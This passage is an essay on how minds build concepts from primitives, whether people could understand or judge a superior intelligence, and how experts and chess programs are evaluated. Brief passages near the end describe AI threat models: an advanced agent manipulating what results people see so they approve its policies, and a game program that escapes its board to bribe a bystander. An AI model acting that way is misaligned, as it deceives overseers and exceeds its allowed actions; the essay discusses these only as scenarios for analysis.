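DreamCoder worked through 109 tasks about lists of numbers in this way and built a library of around 20 operations. One of them returns the nth largest number in a list, using functions that DreamCoder had learned earlier, such as one for finding the maximum. A program can then sort a list by getting the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take over 10^72 years. They say that most of the problems become solvable in practice only once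 DreamCoder has learned such functions.

A larger library also gives the search more to go through. DreamCoder limits this by storing only functions that save space and by using its network to steer the search away from functions that are unlikely to help.

DreamCoder shows that new primitives can make a large difference without changing what a system can compute in principle, since both versions of the sorting program do the same thing. It also provides a working version of chunking. But its library shows which functions are useful for its tasks, and people may use others. The library depends on the starting language too, because DreamCoder measures length in that language. Even so, when it started from a very small set of universal operations, it rediscovered "map", a standard function that applies the same operation to every item in a list. This is encouraging because a primitive that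 turns up from several starting points is less likely to be a product of any one of them.

Later systems kept the growing library but changed how it grows. Stitch (2023) finds shared pieces of code much faster. LILO (2023) uses a language model to help write the programs and to give the learned functions readable names.

### Reusable operations in language models

Ordinary language models don't have a readable library of primitives, so *AlgoTrace* (2025) looks for their primitives in both their written reasoning and their internal activity. It defines an algorithmic primitive as a minimal computational operation observed in a reasoning process. One of its test problems is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find a short route through a set of cities. Its examples of primitives are computing a distance and retrieving the nearest neighbour.

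Labelling the written reasoning is the weaker kind of evidence. Suppose a model writes that city C is closest and goes there next. Observers may label this step either "retrieve the nearest neighbour" or "compute the distances, then take the smallest". Both labels fit the text, which is the equivalence problem again. The model may also have selected C before it wrote anything about distances.

Changing the model's internal activity can provide better evidence. *AlgoTrace* uses function vectors, a technique introduced by Eric Todd and colleagues. Researchers show a model pairs of words, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", and record a pattern of the resulting activity as a long list of numbers, or vector. They then give the model a new word, such as "tall", without any examples, and add the vector to its activity. If the model now answers "short", the vector has caused it to give the opposite.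 *AlgoTrace* extracts vectors for its proposed primitives in the same way. To test transfer, it checks whether a vector from one task has a predictable effect on another. It also combines vectors by simple arithmetic to test whether the operations combine too.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that work of this kind turns primitives into objects researchers can extract, induce and evaluate. This is an advance on labels because adding a vector changes what the model does, which an observer's label cannot do.

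A vector that sets off an operation needn't correspond to a single step, just as pressing one button on a washing machine starts a wash with many stages. *A Compositional Framework* discusses persona vectors, which shift a model's whole manner of behaving, and treats them as influences on which primitives the model uses, not as primitives themselves. So researchers can't conclude that something is minimal just because they can steer it with a vector. What looks like one operation might even be the joint effect of many small processes, like the ones Thomson imagined behind test scores.

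Adding a vector also doesn't show that the model normally uses the operation. To show that, researchers have to suppress the operation and see what fails. This could settle the disagreement over labels. If a model that can no longer compute distances also stops finding the nearest city, it was probably using distances to do so. If it still finds the nearest city, it has another method, and retrieving the nearest neighbour may be a primitive after all. Suppression can also damage unrelated abilities, so researchers should test those too.

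### Judging a list

Suppose a psychologist claims that people compare amounts using three primitives: "more", "less" and "same". A reader can check the claim in five steps.

1. Look for a rival list that can do the same work. "More" is enough by itself, because "A is less than B" means that B is more than A, and "same" means that neither is more.
2. Find something measurable on which the lists disagree. With "more" alone, judging that two amounts are the same takes two comparisons, so it should be slower or produce more mistakes.
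3. Check that the psychologist set any adjustable numbers on one group of tasks and tested the predictions on another.
4. Change one operation and see what else changes. If "less" is just "more" the other way round, people who practise only "more" should improve at both. In a language model, one can add or suppress the operation directly.
5. Start again from a different notation or a different set of basic operations, and see which items come back.

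Several signs suggest that a list of primitives reflects its author's notation. One is that every item corresponds to a common word in the author's language or a command in their favourite programming language. Another is that two people using the list label the same behaviour differently, and no experiment could show which of them is right. A third is that the list gains a new item whenever someone brings up a new task. The list may also never predict a mistake, in which case it probably describes the task rather than the mind doing it.

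## Whether a mind with richer primitives could be understood

A mind might have primitives that no human has, and so be able to use a concept in one step that people would have to assemble from thousands of parts. Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that no human could comprehend such a mind. Sullivan thought people could, given enough time. Philosophers and computer scientists have since defended versions of both positions.

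### Sullivan's universal point

Sullivan based his argument of 3 December 1996 on the programming languages in Hofstadter's book. FlooP can do calculations that BlooP can't, but nobody has found a third language, the hypothetical GlooP, that surpasses FlooP in the same way. Most computer scientists believe none exists, because every general method of computing that people have devised computes only what a Turing machine can.

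Yudkowsky had said he felt vast awe when reading Hofstadter and considered himself an incomplete human. Sullivan compared him to a BlooP that admires FlooP and wrongly concludes that there must be a GlooP. If humans are already at FlooP's level, the Powers (the list's name for superhuman minds) would be vastly better at inventing things, and far more would be obvious to them, but they could comprehend nothing that humans couldn't. Sullivan wasn't sure of this. Two days earlier, he had conceded that the idea removed the philosophical point of the Singularity but not entirely the practical one.

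Yudkowsky replied that the Powers would have semantic primitives that human brains "could only simulate through billions of years of labor", which made Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant". On 9 December, Sullivan answered, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He wrote that a dog given a billion years would still not reach human thought, and that many Turing machines can never imitate a universal one. If humans can simulate the Powers at all, he argued, the gap between them is not like the gap between dogs and humans. He agreed that the difference in speed might matter enormously in practice, but held that people could understand what the Powers invented, and could even invent it themselves given even more time.

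This is a good answer to the comparison with dogs. But Sullivan went on to claim that people could understand the Powers' primitives, when Yudkowsky had said only that people could simulate them.

### Running a program without understanding it

Bostrom challenged that step on the same list in October 1997. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he argued that anyone of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Whatever a superintelligence does is presumably computable, so a person who ran the right program fast enough could be a superintelligence. Bostrom thought that even dogs could perform like geniuses in this way, and he described how.

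Yudkowsky replied that the program would be superintelligent, not whoever carried out its steps. Hal Finney, another regular on the list, made the same objection and added that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, since somebody would first have to write the program. If dogs could run it too, being able to run it would not show that humans understand more than dogs do.

Finney doubted that time alone makes up for a lack of insight. He thought an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long they worked on it, and he suggested a test that would give ordinary people unlimited time to solve hard problems from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. But Finney was talking about inventing a theory, which is harder than understanding one. Thousands of physics students learn general relativity every year, and hardly any of them could have invented it.

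### What unpacking costs

Suppose a superior mind has a concept built in 10 layers, where each part consists of four parts from the layer below, down to primitives that people share. Written out in full, the concept contains 4^10, or about a million, human primitives. Someone who took in one every second without sleeping would need 12 days. A learner who can turn each layer into a chunk needs only one new concept per layer.

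| Layers | Primitives when unpacked | Time at one a second | Concepts to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 12 days | 10 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 20 |
| 28 | 72 million billion | 2.3 billion years | 28 |

So 28 layers are enough to reach Yudkowsky's billions of years. A person who learned one layer's concept each week could learn all 28 in about half a year. The time it takes to simulate a concept is therefore poor evidence about whether people can understand it.

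The last column assumes that each layer uses the same concept from the layer below four times. If each layer has four different concepts, the learner needs up to four times as many lessons, which is still manageable. But if no part ever repeats, a concept with 10 layers contains 349,525 different concepts above the primitives, and chunking saves almost nothing. The dispute between Sullivan and Yudkowsky is then about whether people could learn the layers, which depends partly on how much the concepts reuse the same parts.

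Mathematics shows how deep a structure people can learn. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, studied MathLib, a library of several hundred thousand definitions and theorems written so that a computer can check them. For each entry, they counted the words and symbols in its text, and then the primitive terms it would contain if one kept replacing named items with their definitions until only primitives remained. One entry of 7 words and symbols unpacks into about 10^48 terms. The longest when unpacked, a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10^104. The deepest entries lie about 300 layers above the primitives, and each layer roughly doubles the unpacked length. Yet the typical text has between 50 and 120 words and symbols at nearly every level.

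These counts include much formal detail that mathematicians never think about, so 300 layers in the library correspond to fewer in a person's mind. Still, people wrote and use these entries, even though nobody could unpack the shorter of the two examples in the lifetime of the universe.

Aksenov and colleagues also explain why this can't work for everything. In place notation, a million takes seven digits instead of a million tally marks. But no similar method works for arbitrary strings of letters in which order matters. There are more long strings than short descriptions, so unless the list of names is enormous, some strings will shrink only by a fixed factor. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is the small part of all possible mathematics that compresses well. If they are right, we can't use MathLib to judge whether people could learn a superior mind's concepts, because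 it contains only mathematics that already suited people.

Like us, a superior mind would struggle with incompressible material. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) says that even programs a billion times faster than humans would have to keep to compressible paths, because they could not handle a proof of 10^100 steps either. If each part unpacks into four at the next layer, a mind a billion times faster could unpack only about 15 more layers in the same time.

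But there is a middle range where speed matters a lot. Suppose the shortest proof of some theorem has a trillion steps and no set of definitions makes it shorter. A person could understand any of the steps, but reading them all at one step a second would take about 32,000 years, while a mind a billion times faster would need 17 minutes.

### Why running time matters

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues against treating running time as a mere detail. A philosopher might treat it that way by saying that those 32,000 years are only a practical obstacle, so people can still understand the proof in principle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that nobody should build a philosophy on the difference between 10 seconds and 20. But he thinks some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind, such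 as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

One of Aaronson's examples is about what it means to know something. In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The description "the next prime after it" picks out exactly one number, and we can write a program guaranteed to find that number, but nobody would say that we know it. He suggests that the difference is running time. We have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method that we can prove to be fast for the second.

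The same distinction applies to Sullivan's claim. If people could grasp a Power's idea only by simulating its brain for billions of years, they would understand the idea about as well as we know the next prime.

Aaronson also discusses a giant lookup table like Block's. If two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits, a table of every possible conversation would be finite, but it would not fit in the observable universe. So he thinks we should ask how the time and memory needed for a task grow with its size, not whether the task is computable at all.

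Yet Aaronson had taken Sullivan's side in his blog essay *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that he had real trouble with the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. Since universal machines can all simulate one another, he thought we could still follow history after such AIs arrived, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion". He later conjectured that for any AI that can exist, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k might be something like 10^20, in which case a person would need about 3 trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thought.

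These two positions are compatible, because complexity theory is about how running time grows, and k is a fixed number. But k stays fixed only if people can learn the layers. For someone who has to unpack every concept, the slowdown is about a millionfold for a concept with 10 layers and a trillionfold for one with 20, with no upper limit. The AI would then exceed people in quality as well as speed by the earlier test, which is whether the speed-up needed to close the gap keeps growing.

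### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can always learn the layers. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he believes a true AI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ from a person in kind.

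Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees meant that we lack something no machine can supply, Deutsch thinks that amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

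The second half of this reply is weak, because something that humans can't explain may still have an explanation. Quantum theory was true, and not supernatural, when no living primate could ever have learned it. Deutsch would say that humans crossed a threshold that other primates didn't. That may be so, but his argument was supposed to show that we crossed it, and here he has to assume it.

The first half faces a stronger objection, that having the steps and somewhere to store the results isn't enough for understanding. One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates this with his own childhood. In kindergarten, he could have learned the rules for manipulating the symbols of Boolean logic and used them to carry out any computation. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have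 worked it out again, and he might not even have noticed that it was gone.

Deutsch can fairly answer that the boy grew up and now understands what he was too young for. But the boy's brain matured in the meantime, and an adult trying to follow a superior mind can't count on another such change. The best evidence for Deutsch's view is that people have learned quantum theory, curved space and much else that evolution never prepared them for. That long record of success makes it reasonable to expect more, but it doesn't prove that human understanding has no limit.

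### Cognitive closure

In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans can't understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey can't grasp the concept of an electron. McGinn believes that the property that explains consciousness is an ordinary natural one, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

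McGinn bases his argument on how we get our concepts. Introspection shows us only our experiences, and observing the brain shows us only cells and chemicals. We can also postulate unobserved things, as physicists did with electrons, but he thinks we only postulate things of the same general sort as what we are trying to explain. Starting from cells and chemicals would therefore lead us only to more physical parts, and never to the property that connects them with experience.

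The argument depends mostly on this last premise, which is doubtful. Physicists began with falling stones and orbiting planets and ended up with curved spacetime, which doesn't resemble either.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish theories that people can't represent from theories that they can represent but find impossible to take in. McGinn wants to show that the right theory is of the first kind, but finding a theory impossible to take in doesn't imply that it is out of reach. For example, nobody can picture a ten-dimensional space, but a student can calculate distances in one.

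Someone blind from birth lacks the primitive that sighted people use when they see red, but can still learn which surfaces reflect which wavelengths and predict what sighted people will call red. Similarly, people might be able to describe a superior mind's concept correctly without ever being able to use it in a single step. Whether this counts as understanding depends on what they want to do with the concept. They could answer questions about it, but would probably think with it slowly and clumsily.

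Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with animals because a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas we do understand McGinn's question. One reply uses Noam Chomsky's example of a rat that can learn to run many mazes, but apparently not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. The rat has a problem, since it is looking for the food, but it lacks the concept needed to solve it. So a mind can face a problem whose solution it could never grasp, and humans may do so too. This makes closure possible but doesn't show that any particular problem is an example of it.

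### Insects, firms and horizons

Two years after the first exchange, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) again discussed on the Extropians list whether people could understand posthumans, humanity's successors.

Finney began with the common remark that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects don't understand anything, he said, so we should ask what they can do instead. Their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, ants and cockroaches thrive alongside us. Insects get right the few things about us that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their mental lives.

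The comparison helps because it divides understanding into parts, and a creature can have some without the rest. But it is less reassuring than Finney suggested, because a cockroach's instincts work well only until someone puts out poison, which the cockroach couldn't predict from its model of humans.

Sullivan argued that the Singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go, since people already live with things that are beyond any one of them. He had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Firms make such things by linking many people through language, writing, money and law, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior thinking than any one person could do.

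A 747 has too many parts for one person to understand them all, but somebody understands each part, and an engineer could learn about any one of them. A superior mind's ideas might be like this, in which case a large enough team could understand them collectively. Or the ideas might depend on relating many things at once, so that dividing the work would lose the relationships the team was trying to understand.

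Mike Lorrey suggested that the Singularity is a horizon. The technology that brings people closer to it will also make them smarter, so they will see further and the horizon will recede. They will always regard themselves as ordinary humans, and what they can't comprehend will always be in the future. He expected that people who didn't keep up would be unable to understand those who did.

Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would think of it as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish, and a human, and he doubted that the human mind was flexible enough to absorb it as it had absorbed earlier changes. He also pointed out that a horizon recedes only if the same person keeps walking towards it. One could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but it would be odd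 to say that the embryo had learned to talk. If people have to change that much to understand a superior mind, it is unclear whether they would still be the same people once they understood it.

Sullivan had described a milder case in 1996. An adult from a few thousand years ago might be hopelessly confused by our society, but a baby from that time, raised today, would presumably do as well as any other child. Since the baby would have the same kind of brain as the adult, the adult's difficulty would come from what they had and hadn't learned.

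### Impossible, too slow or not yet learned

Calling an idea beyond human understanding can mean that no person could form the concept, however much time and teaching they had. It can also mean that a person would need more than a lifetime to work through it, or only that nobody has yet learned the concepts it is built from. Someone baffled by the idea can't tell which of these is true.

Trying to teach the idea in stages would help show whether people can understand it. If they can learn each layer in a reasonable time and use it to learn the next, they just hadn't learned the idea yet. If they can follow any given step but there are trillions of steps and no known way to shorten them, the idea would take too long to work through, at least until someone finds a better set of definitions. It is much harder to show that people could never understand the idea, because a lesson may fail only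 because it was taught badly. That would take an argument about how people form concepts, like the one McGinn attempted, or many failures at the same layer by good students with good teachers.

Whether someone can understand such a mind can also depend on their tools and their brain. An idea that would take too long to work through with a pencil may be manageable with a computer, and an altered brain may be able to grasp an idea that no present human brain can. Anyone who claims that a mind is beyond understanding should therefore say who is trying to understand it, with what help and for how long.

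## Recognising and predicting a mind above one's own

People can sometimes tell that a mind is more capable than theirs without understanding it. Patients try to do this whenever they choose a doctor. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), however, Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor, because only someone who knows medicine can check whether the person speaks truly about health and disease and treats patients correctly.

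If he is right, nobody can recognise a skill much greater than their own. A mediocre doctor could check a better doctor's work only as far as their own knowledge went, and no human could tell whether a machine surpassed every doctor. But patients can notice that their fever has gone without knowing why a medicine works. One recovery proves little, since most fevers end by themselves. If a hundred treated patients recover sooner than a hundred similar untreated ones, that is good evidence that the medicine works, and counting them takes no medical training.

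### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a harder version of Plato's puzzle, in which two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which one to trust without becoming an expert. John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust is necessarily blind because the novice doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the novice may still have reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts (including the degrees they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. He was writing about human experts, and some of these sources are much less useful when the candidate surpasses every human.

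Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, or whether the premises support the conclusion. But if one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks a novice can reasonably treat this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. When a mind is far above its audience, winning an argument is still evidence of skill but poor evidence of truth. Suppose such a mind argued for a claim and then against it, and won both times. It would clearly know the material better than its opponents, but it would also have won an argument for something false.

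Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds are multiplied by 16 in total. A follower who repeats everything she says adds nothing to the original factor of 4. Goldman shows that someone who agrees with her only sometimes also adds nothing if he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. By this reasoning, if a thousand copies of a program always give the same answer, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the answer of one copy.

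In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but says that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when people are careful about whom they follow, because a large following is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. This exception doesn't apply to copies of a program, because they didn't choose their original.

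Degrees have a different limitation, which is that examiners pass candidates for mastering the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. They would give full marks both to a machine slightly above their own level and to one far above it, and they might fail a machine that used better methods than theirs. A stronger machine could set the examination, but people would then need a reason to trust that machine.

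Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A novice can ask whether the company that sells a machine also ran its tests. It may be much harder to find out what the machine itself is trying to achieve. Someone with no bias may still know nothing, so evidence about bias can only show people whom to distrust.

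Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, novices can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack. The same goes for someone who keeps repairing cars that other people can't fix.

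Luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. It is a more likely explanation with yes-or-no questions. Someone who guesses on ten of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, but among a thousand guessers there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will. A novice who hears only about the winner should find out how many people tried, or wait for the winner's next ten answers.

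Of the five sources, records lose the least value when no human is good enough to vouch for the candidate. According to *Chess and Informatics*, programs first beat club players in the 1960s, reached master level in 1981, beat a grandmaster in 1988 and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A spectator could have followed this progress by reading the results, even though no human played better than Kasparov.

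For many questions, though, the answer never becomes clear, or becomes clear too late. Goldman concedes that jurors can't collect the track records of the expert witnesses in front of them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether novices can judge experts at all. Its pessimism seems fair for a dispute about which economic policy would have worked better, but not for eclipses or chess.

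### Predicting the result but not the moves

A good record also lets people make predictions, though not of exact moves. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general rule that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one without a machine's help. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI.) A reader of the page objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, but that person would only be running the program, as would someone following Bostrom's similar suggestion of 1997.

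People can't predict Deep Blue's moves, but they can be confident that it will beat them. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of what it will do and more sure of the result.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares predicting a smarter mind to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He also imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it implies that Kasparov will probably win.

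A spectator can make the same predictions about two players' moves but different predictions about their results. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, the spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator is therefore equally unsure of both players' next moves. But a move that the spectator gave a 2 per cent chance is probably good for a reason the spectator missed if Deep Blue plays it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. If the spectator gives the dreadful-looking moves a combined chance of 2 per cent on every turn, RandomBlue has a 55 per cent chance of playing at least one of them over 40 moves.

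The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, tells us how confident to be. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. These are average scores, not chances of winning. A player who averages 0.91 might win 91 games in a hundred and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18.

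This is the formula from item response theory in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty, so it can also rate players above the best human. If one program is 400 points above the world champion and a second is 400 points above the first, the second should score 0.99 against the champion, even if they never meet. People only have to record who won. The formula assumes that no player is unusually good against one particular opponent, but people can check this with more results.

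The record also has to be long enough. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. But if two equal players drew half their games, each would have a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match. So although the match was very strong evidence that Deep Blue was better than almost everyone watching, it was only weak evidence that it was better than Kasparov.

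### What the prediction depends on

Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport only if he knows that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city. He doesn't need a map. The friend's past journeys are evidence that the friend can plan and knows the city, but less reliable evidence of what the friend wants today.

Some readers doubted that intelligence had much to do with this kind of prediction. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one of them noted that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet everyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. That result takes no skill to produce, because more than 99 per cent of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses contain between 450 and 550 heads, whereas very few sequences of turns lead to the airport. The coin's result therefore shows almost no optimization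 power.

A pinball is a better counterexample. Its path is hard to predict, but it nearly always ends up at the bottom, a small part of the table. In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader suggested that the ball "wants" to minimise its energy, but admitted that it might get stuck on the way. This suggests testing whether something finds another route when its path is blocked. A driver will do so when a road is closed, while a ball that rolls into a hollow may stay there.

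We can't be confident of the result if we don't know the agent's goal. If the friend secretly wants Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the friend's better planning makes Yudkowsky less likely to catch it. A good record doesn't rule this out. The friend may have driven him to the airport on time ten times before because they were both flying, and today only Yudkowsky is. A grandmaster letting a child win may look like a bad player to anyone who assumes the grandmaster is trying to win.

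A related problem arises when the weaker party decides what counts as success. Suppose people ask a machine for economic policies and reward the ones they think are good. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that an agent with a realistic understanding of human psychology might work out which results people expect and arrange for them to see those results. The more capable such an agent is, the more confident we can be that people will approve of its policies, whether or not the policies are good. Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won. Where no such rules exist, people need other help judging, such as a proof they can check or a debate between two machines.

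To predict a smarter mind, people also need to know the rules of its environment. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect noughts-and-crosses program can only draw with a human who knows the basic strategy. But this assumes that the program can affect only the board. In one of Arbital's examples, the program turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. In most of life nobody knows all the rules. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner would have no reason to think it would cool a house, but they would notice the cool air once it was running. Unknown rules therefore make it much harder to judge a plan in advance than to judge its results.

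### Superior or only different

A mind can be hard to predict without being superior. A grandmaster can't predict exactly how a beginner will blunder, for example. Vinge's Principle is that a superior player will be unpredictable, not the converse. Arbital notes that a program may search among options that humans find difficult to consider and still be less competent than they are overall, and suggests that most stories about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way.

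To test whether a program's surprising moves are good or bad, observers can write down its chance of winning after each one. Suppose that in each of 100 games, they give the program a 20 per cent chance of winning after a move that looks terrible. If it wins 60 of those games, it understood something they didn't. If it wins only about 20, they judged the moves correctly. The program should also play many different opponents, because a strange style may work only until people get used to it.

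### Recognising design without knowing the goal

All these comparisons assume we know what counts as winning. Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008) asks whether we could recognise intelligence without that knowledge. Suppose explorers on another planet find a gleaming metal machine in which heavy currents run through superconducting cables and dozens of gears mesh perfectly. Most people would conclude that somebody designed it, even if they had no idea what it was for.

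Yudkowsky argues that the explorers recognise solutions to smaller problems that arise in pursuing many different goals. A machine that has to keep working needs parts that keep their shape, which is a reason to use metal. If it generates force in one place and uses it in another, it needs something like gears. He concedes that the explorers must assume the makers' goals have some order. If the makers wanted something completely different at every moment and in every place, a heap of dust would be as likely a design as the machine.

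We can rule out luck fairly easily. If one random shape in a hundred would mesh with its neighbour, the chance of twelve in a row meshing is 1 in 10^24. One gear-shaped stone would be much weaker evidence, especially if the explorers had looked at a million stones.

Natural selection is harder to rule out, because it keeps partial successes and improves on them. Several readers compared the essay to William Paley's argument that living things, like watches, must have a designer. One noted that evolution has produced gears and electric generators. Young planthoppers, for example, have gears that keep their hind legs in step when they jump. So the machine is evidence of optimization, but not necessarily of intelligence.

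To tell these apart, the explorers would have to see more than one machine. A reader in *Seq Rerun Recognizing Intelligence* suggested that alien "bees" might assemble such machines by instinct, in which case the machines should all be similar. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offers speed as a further test in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He estimated that flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people needed only hundreds of person-years to invent it. He added that no beaver could learn to build a dam without the brain machinery its genes build, which can't solve a wide range of new problems. If the explorers found that the makers had produced many very different machines within a few centuries, natural selection would be a poor explanation.

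Another reader objected that nobody can call a machine well made without knowing what it is for, since a bomb works by flying apart. This is a good objection to judging quality but a weaker one to recognising design, because an unexploded bomb still has a casing and a fuse that fit together.

Stephen Wolfram raises a broader doubt in *A New Kind of Science*. He thinks sophisticated computation is easy to find, and that we call it intelligent only when its details resemble our own. Yudkowsky's argument needs less resemblance than this suggests, because creatures quite unlike us might also need to move force from one place to another. But Wolfram gives a good reason not to conclude much when we fail to see design. The person from the eleventh century, for example, might take a broken air conditioner for an odd piece of metal.

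Even if the explorers are sure somebody designed the machine, they can't be sure that its makers are smarter than humans. They could measure the cables and find that these outperform anything human engineers have made. That would show the makers know more about superconductors, but the makers may simply have been working on them for ten thousand years.

### Mill's competent judges

Another approach is to ask someone who has experience of both minds, as John Stuart Mill did for pleasures in *Utilitarianism*. Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill thought only experienced and competent people could measure the quality or quantity of pleasures. He held that if all or almost all of those who know two pleasures well decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any sense of moral duty, that one is more desirable. Mill also applied this to whole lives. He thought it better to be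 Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and said that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side.

Under Mill's rule, only a mind that knows both sides can judge between them. The lower mind can't do this, however honest or careful it is, because it has never had the higher mind's thoughts and can't compare them with its own. No human could therefore judge a superhuman mind. The superhuman mind might not qualify either, since it may never have been human, just as people have never been dogs and don't know what it is like to follow a scent across a field. If neither mind knows both sides, Mill's rule doesn't rank them.

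Someone who started out human and became superhuman would qualify. But she would be judging her own case, and Goldman tells novices to look for that kind of interest. The change might also have altered her preferences. People with an addiction know life with and without the drug, and many of them keep taking it. Mill answers such cases by saying that people who settle for lower pleasures have often lost the capacity for higher ones. That may be true, but it lets his supporters dismiss almost any witness who disagrees with them.

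Even a fair vote would only show which mind people would rather have, which may not be the more capable one. Someone might much prefer being a poet to being an engineer without solving more problems as a poet. Mill's rule works best for comparing ability when the judge is more able than both candidates, as when a chess master compares an amateur with a beginner. At the top of the range, the rule would require a judge superior to both of the minds being compared, but a spectator who has never played at Deep Blue's level can still count its wins.

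## Checking work one could not have done

A spectator has to count many wins before they are good evidence of skill. People can judge some work from a single piece, because they can check it directly even if they could never have produced it.

Suppose a logic puzzle has 50 yes-or-no variables and 200 clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution must satisfy every clause. There are about 10^15 ways to assign values to the variables, so a computer that tries a billion a second needs about 13 days to go through them all. With 100 variables, it would need about 40 trillion years. But if someone proposes a solution to the original puzzle, a verifier (a judge who checks an answer without having to find it) only has to check each clause in turn, which takes 200 steps.

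One correct solution is also enough to rule out a lucky guess. A clause with three variables excludes one combination in eight, so if the clauses are random, a guess satisfies all 200 clauses about once in 400 billion tries.

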